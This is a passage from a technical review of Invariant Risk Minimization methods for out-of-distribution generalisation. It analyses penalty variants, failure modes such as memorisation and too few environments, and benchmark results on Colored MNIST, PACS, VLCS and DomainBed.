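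Zhang and colleagues' own method, BLOC-IRM, fits a classifier to each environment, averages the classifiers' weights to form a single classifier, and penalises that classifier's gradient in every environment. In their tests it had the highest average accuracy on nearly every dataset, but usually by less than a percentage point. Yoshida and Slavakis later found that it did worse than two other methods on average across four datasets, with 64.2% accuracy compared with 68.2% for IRMv1 and 68.8% for BIRM.

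### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis want the penalty to account for environments more extreme than those in the training data. REx began with the same idea for the loss. The loss in a mixture of two environments is the same mixture of their two losses, so one can compute it for an imaginary mixture in which one environment has a negative weight. This does not work for the IRMv1 penalty, which averages the gradient over an environment and then squares it. Yoshida and Slavakis reverse the order and square each example's gradient before averaging:

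$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim e}\Big[\big|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\;\ell(w\cdot\Phi(x),\,y)\big|^2\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example. $J_e$ is an ordinary average over the data, so the penalty in a mixture is the mixture of the penalties. The next step is to find the mixture with the largest penalty. For two environments,

$$C = \max_{a_1 + a_2 = 1,\;\; a_1, a_2 \ge a_{\min}} \; a_1 J_1 + a_2 J_2$$

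The expression is linear in the weights, so the maximum gives the environment with the smaller penalty as little weight as possible, $a_{\min}$, and the other the remaining $1 - a_{\min}$. With $a_{\min} = -1$ the result is

$$C = 2 J_{\text{larger}} - J_{\text{smaller}}$$

On Colored MNIST, weights of 2 and −1 correspond to an imaginary environment where colour matches the label 2 × 80 − 90 = 70% of the time. Yoshida and Slavakis extrapolated no further than this in their image experiments. Reaching the test environment, where colour matches only 10% of the time, would take weights of 8 and −7.

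Their second version avoids the maximum, which can switch abruptly from one environment to another during training. It adds up the penalties and includes their variance, weighted by a constant $\gamma$:

$$C_{\text{v}} = \sum_e J_e + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{J_e\}\big)$$

Whether either version can still vanish under memorisation is easy to check. Suppose the slope of each example's loss changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the classifier changes. The argument that bounds the IRMv1 penalty then applies to each example separately, so an example's squared gradient is at most $2L$ times its loss. Averaging gives

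$$J_e \le 2L\,R^e$$

If the risk falls to zero in every environment while $L$ stays bounded, all the $J_e$ go to zero, and so do both new penalties. The logistic loss gives actual values for four kinds of network, each as confident as its accuracy justifies except in the last row:

| Network on Colored MNIST | IRMv1 penalty | Average of $J_e$ | $C$ with $a_{\min} = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | 0 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
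| Follows colour | 0.0075 | 0.384 | 0.700 |
| Follows colour, and has memorised enough exceptions to be 90% right in both environments | 0 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| Has memorised every label, with a margin of 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |

The new penalty does better with partial memorisation. In the third network, the gradients of the right and wrong predictions cancel on average, so the IRMv1 penalty doesn't reflect the network's use of colour. The new penalty squares the gradients before averaging them, so they don't cancel, and it is almost twice as large for this network as for the shape rule.

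But the penalty favours complete memorisation more than before. The average of the squared gradients equals the square of their average plus their variance, and label noise makes that variance large even for the ideal shape rule. The shape rule therefore has a penalty of 0.226, while a network that has memorised everything has almost none. A network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its outputs towards zero.

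With the penalty weight of one million that Yoshida and Slavakis used, a network that follows colour and memorises the exceptions should have a far lower objective than one that follows shape with normal confidence. So should a network whose outputs are close to zero. The trained networks apparently reached neither solution. The variance version scored 68.1% on the test environment, which is too high for the first. If its outputs had been close to zero, its confidence would have been about 50% and its calibration error about 18 points, instead of the reported 10.5. Either training stopped well short of the minimum or the code differs from the published formula, so the formula alone does not explain why the method works.

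The main experiments used ResNet-18 and the full datasets. Colored FashionMNIST is built like Colored MNIST, with pictures of clothing instead of digits. These are the test accuracies, with the average calibration error in the last column (lower is better):

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
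| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 36.8 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 | 68.2 | 16.4 |
| IRMv1, variance | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 | 69.3 | 16.1 |
| IRMv1, maximum | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 | 68.0 | 15.2 |
| BIRM | 66.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 | 16.3 |
| BIRM, variance | 69.0 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 56.6 | 69.5 | 16.6 |
| BIRM, maximum | 66.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 56.7 | 67.6 | 15.3 |

The variance version improves IRMv1 by 3.4 points and BIRM by 2.5 on Colored MNIST, and changes little elsewhere. On PACS, ERM is still slightly ahead of every IRM method. The maximum version gives IRMv1 and BIRM their best calibration but lowers their average accuracy. The variance version slightly worsens BIRM's average calibration.

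Even the gain on Colored MNIST may be partly due to tuning. Yoshida and Slavakis chose among ten values of $\gamma$ and ten of $a_{\min}$, and they used data from the test environment to select models on the two coloured datasets. Plain IRMv1 has neither setting, and they kept its penalty weight fixed.

Two other results bear on overfitting. During the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy was lower than that of the new versions. Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern. However, at least with 50,000 images, making the model almost 40 times as large did little harm. IRMv1's accuracy fell by only one point, from 65.7% to 64.7%, when the model grew from a network of 0.3 million parameters to a ResNet-18 of 11.7 million.

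The clearest gains came in a linear regression with five invariant and five spurious features, where memorisation was impossible. Each environment had 1,000 examples and its own noise level. With noise levels of 0.2 and 1, the maximum version reduced the average squared weight on the spurious features from 0.46 to 0.21. With levels of 0.2 and 0.6, it reduced the weight only from 0.69 to 0.56. Extrapolation thus helps mainly when environments are too similar, but it helps little when they are very similar.

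A more direct way to get new environments is to generate data for them. *diffIRM* (2025) uses a diffusion model to do this for forecasting on graphs, such as road networks. It alters the parts of the input that depend on the environment, then penalises the gap between a shared predictor and separate predictors fitted to each generated environment. This is the InvRat penalty applied to generated data, and it too is zero if the shared predictor fits all of those data perfectly.

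### The information bottleneck

A penalty can also fail without any memorisation. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a case with unlimited data. An invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ is 0 or 1 and always equals the label. A spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}}$ is also 0 or 1 and usually equals it. The classifier predicts 1 when

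$$w_{\text{inv}}\,x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}} \ge \tfrac12\,(w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}})$$

Every classifier with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|$ makes no errors in any training environment. If the risk is the share of wrong predictions, all these classifiers satisfy the IRM constraint, and adding environments of the same kind does not rule any of them out. For example, a classifier with weights of 1 and 0.5 is always right as long as both features are 0 or 1. But if a new environment contains an example with $x_{\text{inv}} = 0$ and $x_{\text{spu}} = 3$, the weighted sum is 1.5, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so the prediction is wrong.

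The proposed remedy is to choose the solution whose representation carries the least information about the input. Here that is the one with the lowest entropy, a measure of how varied the representation's values are. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the weighted sum can be 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5. If the two labels are equally common and the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time, the sum's entropy is 1.47 bits. Without the spurious feature, the sum can only be 0 or 1, and its entropy is 1 bit. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that adding this criterion to invariance solves such problems, provided the invariant features take the same range of values in training and testing. Adding it also preserves IRM's guarantee for linear regression.

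Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) put the same idea into an objective for neural networks in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*:

$$\max_\Phi \; I(\Phi(X); Y) \;-\; \lambda\, I(Y; E \mid \Phi(X)) \;-\; \beta\, I(X; \Phi(X))$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another, and $E$ is the environment. The first term favours representations that predict the label. The second penalises any advantage from knowing the environment, measured in practice as the gap between two predictors, as in InvRat. The third term is the bottleneck. To estimate it, the feature extractor adds random noise to the representation, and a penalty applies when the result differs from a fixed reference distribution.

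The main targets are spurious features that look invariant because there are too few environments, and classifiers that use a spurious feature because it leaves only a few exceptions to handle. The second is close to the mechanism Sagawa and colleagues used to explain spurious features in large networks.

A network that has memorised every label, however, may pass on only the label, which is one bit per image when the two classes are equally common. A network that passes on only whether the digit is below 5 also passes on one bit, so by this measure the bottleneck does not favour it over the network that memorised the labels.

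A simpler version called IB-IRM may discourage memorisation more. Yoshida and Naganuma describe it as adding the variance of the network's outputs, times a constant $\gamma$, to the IRMv1 objective. A network that memorises every label with a margin of 10 has outputs of ±10, with a variance of 100, whereas the ideal shape rule on Colored MNIST has an output variance of 1.2.

With an IRMv1 penalty weight of 10,000, the shape rule has a lower objective than a network that memorises everything with equal margins if $\gamma$ is above about 0.008. It has a lower objective than a network that memorises just enough exceptions to be 90% right in both environments only if $\gamma$ is above 0.066. Above 0.108, a network that outputs zero for every image has the lowest objective. The useful range is therefore narrow, from 0.066 to 0.108, and sampling noise in the IRMv1 penalty would shrink or even eliminate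 it.

Li and colleagues tested several versions on two artificial tasks. In the first, each of ten digits has its own colour, which appears on all of its images in one training environment and 90% of them in the other. The test images have random colours. The second task adds coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs, with a different pattern for each class. The lines appear on half of each class's training images and on none of the test images. Li and colleagues don't mention label noise in their description of either task.

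| Method | Coloured digits, test accuracy (%) | Photographs with lines, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.2 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| ERM with bottleneck | 58.5 | 69.7 |
| IRM with bottleneck (IB-IRM) | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 74.2 | 71.0 |

The bottleneck helps in every comparison. On the photographs, it helps even without an invariance penalty, and IRM alone does far worse than ERM. Li and colleagues also removed the invariance term and the bottleneck from their own method, one at a time, but those results are unreliable. They report the same test accuracies (69.52% and 66.93%) and the same standard deviations for both tasks, so at least one pair is almost certainly a copying error.

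Too strong an information bottleneck removes useful features along with spurious ones. On rotated digits, raising its strength, $\beta$, from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 63.2%. *DivIL* (2025) argues that ordinary invariance penalties can cause a similar problem, which it calls over-invariance. With few training environments, a method may discard an invariant feature because its relation to the label appears to vary. A stronger penalty would make this worse.

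The bottleneck also did well in Yoshida and Naganuma's calibration study. On Colored MNIST, increasing the variance penalty improved both accuracy and calibration in the test environment. Across rotated digits, PACS and VLCS, the variance of the calibration error between environments averaged 9.4 for IB-IRM, lower than for ERM, IRMv1 or BIRM. Yoshida and Naganuma rank IB-IRM first, although in their own figures IRM Game has a slightly lower average of 9.2. On PACS alone, the variance was 22.1 for IB-IRM but 6.2 for PAIR, which balances the ordinary loss against the IRMv1 and REx penalties.

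The study does not show that the bottleneck removes spurious features or prevents memorisation. Penalising output variance directly discourages extreme confidence, so calibration could improve even if the network used the same features. Comparing calibration on training and held-out images would be a better test for memorisation. A network that has memorised its labels is almost certain and almost always right on the training images, so it looks well calibrated there, but it would be overconfident on new ones.

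### Total variation

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, connect IRM with total variation, which adds up how much brightness changes across an image. Keeping total variation low removes noise from the image. Lai and Wang replace brightness with the risk, and position in the image with the classifier. Under certain conditions, the IRMv1 penalty is then a form of total variation that squares each change.

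In image processing, adding up absolute changes preserves sharp edges better than adding up squared ones. Lai and Wang therefore propose a penalty that averages the absolute size of the gradient over environments and then squares the result. They expect the risk to stay constant over ranges of environments, with any changes confined to sharp steps. If the gradients in two environments have sizes $g_1$ and $g_2$, the penalties compare as follows:

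$$\text{IRMv1: } \frac{g_1^2 + g_2^2}{2}, \qquad \text{total variation: } \left(\frac{g_1 + g_2}{2}\right)^2$$

The second is never larger than the first, and the two are equal when $g_1 = g_2$. For the colour rule on Colored MNIST, both gradients have size 0.087, so the new penalty changes nothing. Like IRMv1's penalty, it vanishes if the network has memorised every label.

In the experiments, the new penalty mostly brought small gains over IRM. On simulated data with one invariant and one spurious feature, accuracy in the worst test environment rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiles and gender was the spurious feature, it rose from 80.8% to 81.2%. The largest change was on house prices, where models trained on older houses were tested on houses built after 1950. The average squared error fell from 0.82 to 0.44, but ERM also scored 0.44.

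Lai and Wang also prove that no fixed penalty weight can guarantee the best worst-case risk over all environments, and that the weight has to depend on the feature extractor. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) build on this result in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* by learning the weight during training. The network's parameters change to lower the whole objective, while the parameters that set the weight change to strengthen the penalty. They report better results than the fixed-weight version in most of their tests. Although a learned weight can adapt when the penalty is small, it has no effect once memorisation has reduced the penalty to zero.

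## Which failures of IRM would remain without overfitting?

With unlimited data from every training environment, no network could make the penalty vanish by memorising the examples. IRM could still select a model that relies on spurious features. Bayesian penalties, sparsity limits or weight decay would not necessarily prevent this.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs when data are unlimited. In their model, an example with label $y$ (+1 or −1) has some invariant features and $d_e$ spurious ones. In environment $e$, the spurious features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, so their relation to the label changes with $\mu_e$. If the input is a linear function of all these features, the outcome depends on the number of training environments,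 $E$:

- If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that meets the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features meets the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant model. IRM's solution is then the wrong one.

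The second case arises because several unstable features can add up to one that looks stable. Take a combination $p^\top z$ of the spurious features $z$, where $p$ has length 1. Its best coefficient in environment $e$ is $2p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, which is the same everywhere if

$$p^\top \mu_e = k\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

This gives $E$ equations with $d_e + 1$ unknowns (the entries of $p$, and $k$), which always have a non-zero solution when $E \le d_e$.

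Suppose two spurious features have variance 1, with means (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both environments. A classifier that uses only this sum is wrong on 1.7% of training examples, compared with 16% for one that uses an invariant feature whose mean is one standard deviation from zero. If the means become (−2, −1) in a new environment, the classifier based on the sum is wrong on 98% of examples. A third training environment with means (1, 1) would show that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there is 2.

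Colored MNIST has two environments and only one spurious feature, so by analogy it has just enough environments. Photographs from two hospitals could differ in dozens of ways, so two environments might be too few.

For nonlinear representations, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a bad model as follows:

1. Draw a ball around $\mu_e$ and another around $-\mu_e$ for each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all its examples.
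2. Inside the balls, let the feature extractor pass on only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, let it pass on everything.
4. On top, use the classifier that ERM would learn from all the features.

With 100 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius 14, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of that share, so it is practically zero. If there are two training environments and the mean of a new environment is at least 34 away from the centre of every ball, about 98% or more of the new environment's examples fall outside the balls, where the model behaves exactly like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough in the new environment, the model is wrong more than 95% of the time there.

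The theorem shows that such a model exists, and similar results hold for REx. It does not show that training finds the model. The model's loss is almost the same as the invariant model's, so gradient descent has little tendency to move towards it. But no realistic amount of extra data from the same environments would be enough to distinguish the two models.

### When IRMv1 accepts the wrong model

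IRMv1 tests only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the risk, which is weaker than the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows the difference in a problem with two binary features, which stand for the shape and colour in Colored MNIST. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 10% in the test environment. With squared error and unlimited data, the solutions are as follows. The predictions are for images whose shape indicates a label of +1:

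| Method | Prediction if colour agrees | Prediction if colour disagrees | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and raising the penalty weight increases this reliance. Its predictions are too strong when shape and colour agree and too weak when they disagree. The two errors cancel when averaged, so no rescaling of the predictions helps in either environment. Retraining a more flexible classifier on the same output would show that the model is not invariant. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) makes a similar point about IRM in general, tracing the loss of invariance to the restriction to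 linear classifiers.

Adding more environments of the same kind cannot rule this model out. The derivative that IRMv1 penalises is linear in how often colour matches the label, so if it is zero in two environments, it is zero in all of them. IRMv1 would select the invariant model only if colour matched the label between 29% and 71% of the time on average, because the invariant model would then have the lower loss.

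All three models in the table predict the label that the shape indicates, so each has 90% accuracy in the test environment, and only their confidence differs. The extra solution disappears once more than 14.6% of labels contradict the shape. In Colored MNIST 25% do, so the extra solution doesn't exist there, at least with squared error. When the researchers trained networks on Colored MNIST images with the probabilities from the example, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, so the failure was milder than the theory predicts.

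The original constraint can also lead to a poor choice when there are several invariant models. In another example from the same paper, one invariant model has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. A second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies from −1/6 to 1/3. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second model, whose loss can rise to 0.50 in other environments.

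### Representations that do not overlap

The IRM constraint compares environments only at representation values that occur in more than one of them. A network that can recognise the environment could therefore map each environment to its own set of values, and a single classifier could then be optimal for all of them.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a failure of this kind on a variant of Colored MNIST. In the first environment 90% of images belong to class 1, and in the second only 10% do. If the representation encodes only which environment an image came from, the best classifier predicts class 1 with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. This satisfies IRM's constraint and is right 90% of the time. A classifier that uses shape is right only 75% of the time, so IRM selects the environment instead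 of shape.

Their images have three colours, which indicate both the class and the environment. A parameter $\rho$ sets how strong these links are. The remedy they propose adds a second penalty, which makes images of the same class have similar representations in every environment. These are the test accuracies in per cent, for the better of their two versions:

| Method | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.85$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
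|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Matching representations, without IRM | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| Matching representations, with IRM | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| Oracle | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The combination comes within three points of the oracle at $\rho = 0.8$ but does not help at 0.9.

Whether this failure requires a large network depends on how different the environments look. If two hospitals use different scanners, a small network can tell their images apart, and the failure persists with unlimited data. In the original Colored MNIST, the two training environments look almost identical, so the failure would require a network to memorise which environment each image came from, and enough data would prevent that.

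Even without overfitting, the network could get a lower loss by memorising the environments. It could predict from colour with 80% confidence in the first environment and 90% in the second, which would make the IRMv1 and InvRat penalties zero. Its average loss would be 0.41, compared with 0.56 for the shape rule. REx would still penalise it, because its losses in the two environments would differ (0.50 and 0.33).

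The images that Guo and colleagues used fall between these cases. At $\rho = 0.9$, only 5% of images in the second environment are green, and class 1 makes up 10% of those green images, compared with 99% in the first environment. A representation based on colour alone therefore still overlaps between environments and violates the constraint. Either the penalty was too weak to enforce the constraint, or the networks had memorised something as well. Guo and colleagues chose a convolutional network for its greater predictive power but did not compare network sizes, so we can't tell from their results how much memorisation contributed.

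### When the penalty conflicts with the loss

Relying on colour lowers the training loss but raises the penalty, so the two gradients often conflict. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the loss and the penalty as separate objectives. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model improves one objective without worsening another. In the example with two binary features, the invariant model is not Pareto optimal for the loss and the IRMv1 penalty, because the model IRMv1 selects also has zero penalty and a lower loss. Changing the penalty weight or the optimiser cannot make the invariant model Pareto optimal.

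Adding the REx penalty does change it, since the bad model has different losses in the two environments. Chen and colleagues prove that the combination recovers the invariant models for this family of problems. Two practical difficulties remain. Minimising a weighted sum cannot reach every Pareto optimal model, and the result depends heavily on the penalty weight and on how long ERM runs first. Their method, PAIR, adjusts the weights during training to keep the objectives close to a chosen balance. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

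| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST with 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| IRMv1 and REx, fixed weights | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| IRMv1 and REx, PAIR | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 86.5 |

IRMv1 does poorly on the second task. Changing the penalty to REx gains 6 points there, and PAIR adds less than 1 more. On these tasks, the choice of penalty matters more than how it is balanced against the loss.

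A penalty is also of little use if the network has not learned the invariant feature. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, find that a network trained with ERM rarely learns new features when it is then trained with an objective such as IRM. This is plausible for IRMv1, because its penalty is zero for a network that outputs zero for every image. Only the loss pushes the network to learn shapes, and the loss has little influence on the gradient while the penalty is active with a weight of 10,000.

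Their remedy trains the network in rounds on different subsets of the data, so that it keeps the features it has and learns others. Running ERM for longer could teach the network more features too, but it would give a large network more time to memorise labels. It is uncertain how often missing features are the main problem. Last-layer retraining succeeds on Waterbirds and CelebA, which suggests that ERM had already learned useful features on those datasets.

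### Shrinking a feature without removing it

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) uses Landau's theory of phase transitions to work out how strong a penalty must be to remove a spurious feature. The theory describes how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. The paper's simplest model predicts the label as $\beta x$, where $\beta = w\theta$ is the product of the weights in two layers. Training minimises squared error plus weight decay, with unlimited data.

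When $w$ and $\theta$ are small, the terms of lowest order decide what happens. A penalty on $w^2$ is of second order and can stop the feature from growing at all. A penalty on $\beta^2 = w^2\theta^2$ is of fourth order and only limits how large the feature becomes. With strengths $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ for the two kinds, the final size is

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}$$

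Here $a$ is the average of $xy$, $m$ the average of $x^2$, $\mu$ the weight decay, and $\gamma$ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. If $a = 0.5$, $m = 2.25$, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$, then $\beta$ is 0.133 without a penalty. A second-order penalty removes the feature completely at a strength of 1.05, but a fourth-order penalty of strength 100 still leaves $\beta$ at 0.003.

The IRMv1 penalty is of fourth order, and so is the REx penalty if a model without the spurious feature has the same risk in every environment. Both should therefore shrink the feature gradually but never remove it at any finite penalty weight. If those risks differ, the REx penalty gains a second-order term, which can suppress or encourage the feature.

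The theory also predicts that IRMv1 behaves less regularly than REx. Let $a_e$ be the average of $xy$ in environment $e$, and suppose $x^2$ averages 1 everywhere. The two penalties are

$$\text{IRMv1: } \text{average of } \beta^2(\beta - a_e)^2, \qquad \text{REx: } \mathrm{Var}(a_e)\,\beta^2$$

For a spurious feature with $a_e$ equal to 0.6 and 0.8 in two environments, ERM without weight decay gives $\beta = 0.7$. The REx penalty falls steadily as $\beta$ shrinks, and the REx solution is $0.7/(1 + 0.02\lambda)$, which is 0.23 at $\lambda = 100$ and 0.0035 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. The IRMv1 penalty is 0.005 at $\beta = 0.7$, rises to 0.016 at 0.35, and is zero at 0, so training has to pass through models with a higher penalty to reduce $\beta$ to zero. This fits the prediction that the feature's size under IRMv1 may not fall steadily as the penalty weight increases and can then drop suddenly.

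Wang and colleagues found the same general patterns in small ReLU networks. They also trained a larger network on MNIST digits in four environments, with a bright patch in the corner as the spurious feature. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. When all environments contained the same digits with the same label errors, REx reduced the patch's effect on the output to 0.6% of what it was under ERM. The test AUC rose from 0.215 to 0.735, close to the maximum possible using shape alone.

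When each environment contained different digits, REx did much worse. At the setting described in detail, 9% of the patch's effect remained and the test AUC was 0.545. Each environment also had only a quarter as many images in this version, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. The sampling noise described earlier may be part of the cause, and more data would reduce it even though it involves no memorisation.

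### Telling the causes apart

The causes respond differently to four tests. The predictions below assume that "good features" include the invariant feature but may include spurious ones too:

| Cause of failure | More data from the same environments | Penalty on held-out examples | More environments | Starting from good features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels | Helps | Higher than in training | Little effect if the total number of examples stays the same | Helps if the features stay fixed |
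| Too few environments | No effect | As low as in training | Helps if they differ enough | Little effect |
| IRMv1 accepts a non-invariant model | No effect | As low as in training | Helps only if the invariant model then has the lower loss | Little effect |
| Images reveal their environment | No effect | As low as in training | Helps if their representations overlap | Little effect |
| Invariant feature never learned | Little effect | Similar to training | Little effect | Helps |

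Adding data is the simplest test, but it also makes the penalty less noisy. It therefore works best together with a second test, widening the network on the same data, which should make memorisation worse.

The network described earlier follows colour and memorises just enough exceptions to bring its IRMv1 penalty to zero in training. On new images from the first environment, its penalty rises to 0.048.

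However, a high held-out penalty does not show which feature a network follows. If a network follows shape but has memorised every label with a margin of 10, its held-out penalty is about 6.3 in each environment, because it is overconfident. An equally confident network that follows colour has penalties of about 4 and 1 in the two environments. Comparing held-out accuracy between environments is more informative, because it differs only for the network that follows colour. This difference could also help to choose a sparsity limit.

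When researchers test whether more environments help, they should keep the total number of examples constant so that they don't also test the effect of more data. The new environments must also weaken the spurious correlation or vary it in new ways. For example, data from ten hospitals with the same scanner and similar patients may be little more useful than data from two.

An improvement from starting with good features is also hard to interpret if those features stay fixed. The last layer may have too few weights to memorise the labels, so the network could previously have lacked the right features or been memorising. Training the whole network from the same starting point can distinguish these causes. If it continues to use shape, missing features were probably the problem. If it returns to colour and the penalty is low only on the training images, the cause is memorisation. If the penalty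 is also low on held-out images, the objective or the environments are at fault, and neither more data nor a smaller network is likely to help.

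## What happens outside the coloured-image benchmarks?

On ordinary image datasets, IRM usually does no better than well-tuned ERM. It does much better on text when researchers build the training environments so that a known spurious feature varies between them. Few of these experiments test overfitting directly, and some use models too small to memorise their data.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

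*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for fairly comparing methods that aim to generalise to new environments. Besides Colored MNIST, PACS and VLCS, its datasets include OfficeHome (everyday objects in several visual styles) and TerraIncognita (wild animals photographed by cameras in different places). Each method is tested with 20 random sets of hyperparameters and three trials. According to Dranker and colleagues, ERM beat every other method after careful tuning. Its lead over IRM is less than one point in the averages that Huang and colleagues compared.

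Such comparisons depend on how researchers choose among the 20 sets. DomainBed offers three rules:

- Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
- Leave out one training environment at a time and choose the settings that do best on it.
- Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment.

The third rule can overstate a method's accuracy in two ways. First, it reveals which feature to avoid. On Colored MNIST, models that use shape score higher than models that use colour on data from the test environment, but not on held-out training data. Second, it rewards methods whose results vary a lot. If the test accuracies of 20 runs follow a normal distribution, the best run is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best run would therefore add about 9 points for a method with a standard deviation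 of 5 points, but only about 2 for a method with the same average and a standard deviation of 1 point.

The BIRM experiments took their network width and weight decay from Arjovsky and colleagues' search, so test data influenced the results at least indirectly. This does not necessarily favour BIRM, because the search was for good IRMv1 settings. A larger concern is that Lin and colleagues do not report how they chose the spread of BIRM's noise. The corresponding setting in SparseIRM is the limit on active weights. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, changing this limit moved average accuracy by up to 4.5 points, so choosing it on test data could raise accuracy by more than SparseIRM's one-point lead over ERM.

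### Can a penalty resist memorisation?

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, argue that some of these methods help because they hinder memorisation of wrong labels. This is compatible with the finding that memorisation makes the penalty vanish, because a penalty can make a solution harder to reach during training even if it is zero at that solution.

Their theorem first explains why label noise hurts ERM. As in Sagawa and colleagues' analysis, training prefers the linear classifier with the smallest weights, and each memorised example adds to them. Suppose the spurious feature matches the correct label with probability $\gamma$, and a share $\eta$ of the $n$ labels is then flipped at random. A classifier that uses the invariant feature has to memorise $n\eta$ examples. One that uses the spurious feature has to memorise $n[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta]$, which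 is larger by

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

Let $C$ be the average cost of memorising one example, measured in squared weight. The spurious classifier has the smaller weights overall if

$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left-hand side is how much less squared weight the spurious feature itself needs. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, the spurious classifier has 10 exceptions to memorise and the invariant one has none. If 25% of the labels are wrong, they have 255 and 250, so the invariant classifier's advantage falls from 10 examples to 5. More data increases the advantage again. In a simulation with these values of $n$ and $\gamma$, ERM classified the exceptions almost perfectly without label noise but much worse with it. Colored MNIST is even harder because its colours follow the flipped labels, so colour has fewer exceptions than shape.

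For IRMv1, Qiao and Low write the gradient as the ERM gradient times a coefficient. If $\varphi$ is the network's output for an example with label $y$ (0 or 1) and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the coefficient is

$$\alpha = 1 + 2\lambda\varphi\big[\sigma(\varphi) - y + \varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)(1-\sigma(\varphi))\big]$$

A negative coefficient reverses the step, so training makes the network less confident in the label. With $y = 1$ and $\lambda = 100$, the coefficient is about −25 at an output of 0.5. Qiao and Low conclude that a strong penalty stops the network from becoming confident enough to memorise noisy labels. But their formula gives about +27 at an output of 5. The bracket turns positive above an output of roughly 1.28, where the IRMv1 penalty peaks, so the penalty resists memorisation below that output and speeds it up above it.

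The formula is also exact only for an environment with a single example, because IRMv1 averages the derivative over the environment before squaring it. If $G_e$ is that average, the coefficient for an example with $y = 1$ becomes

$$\alpha = 1 + 2\lambda\, G_e\,\big(1 - \varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)\big)$$

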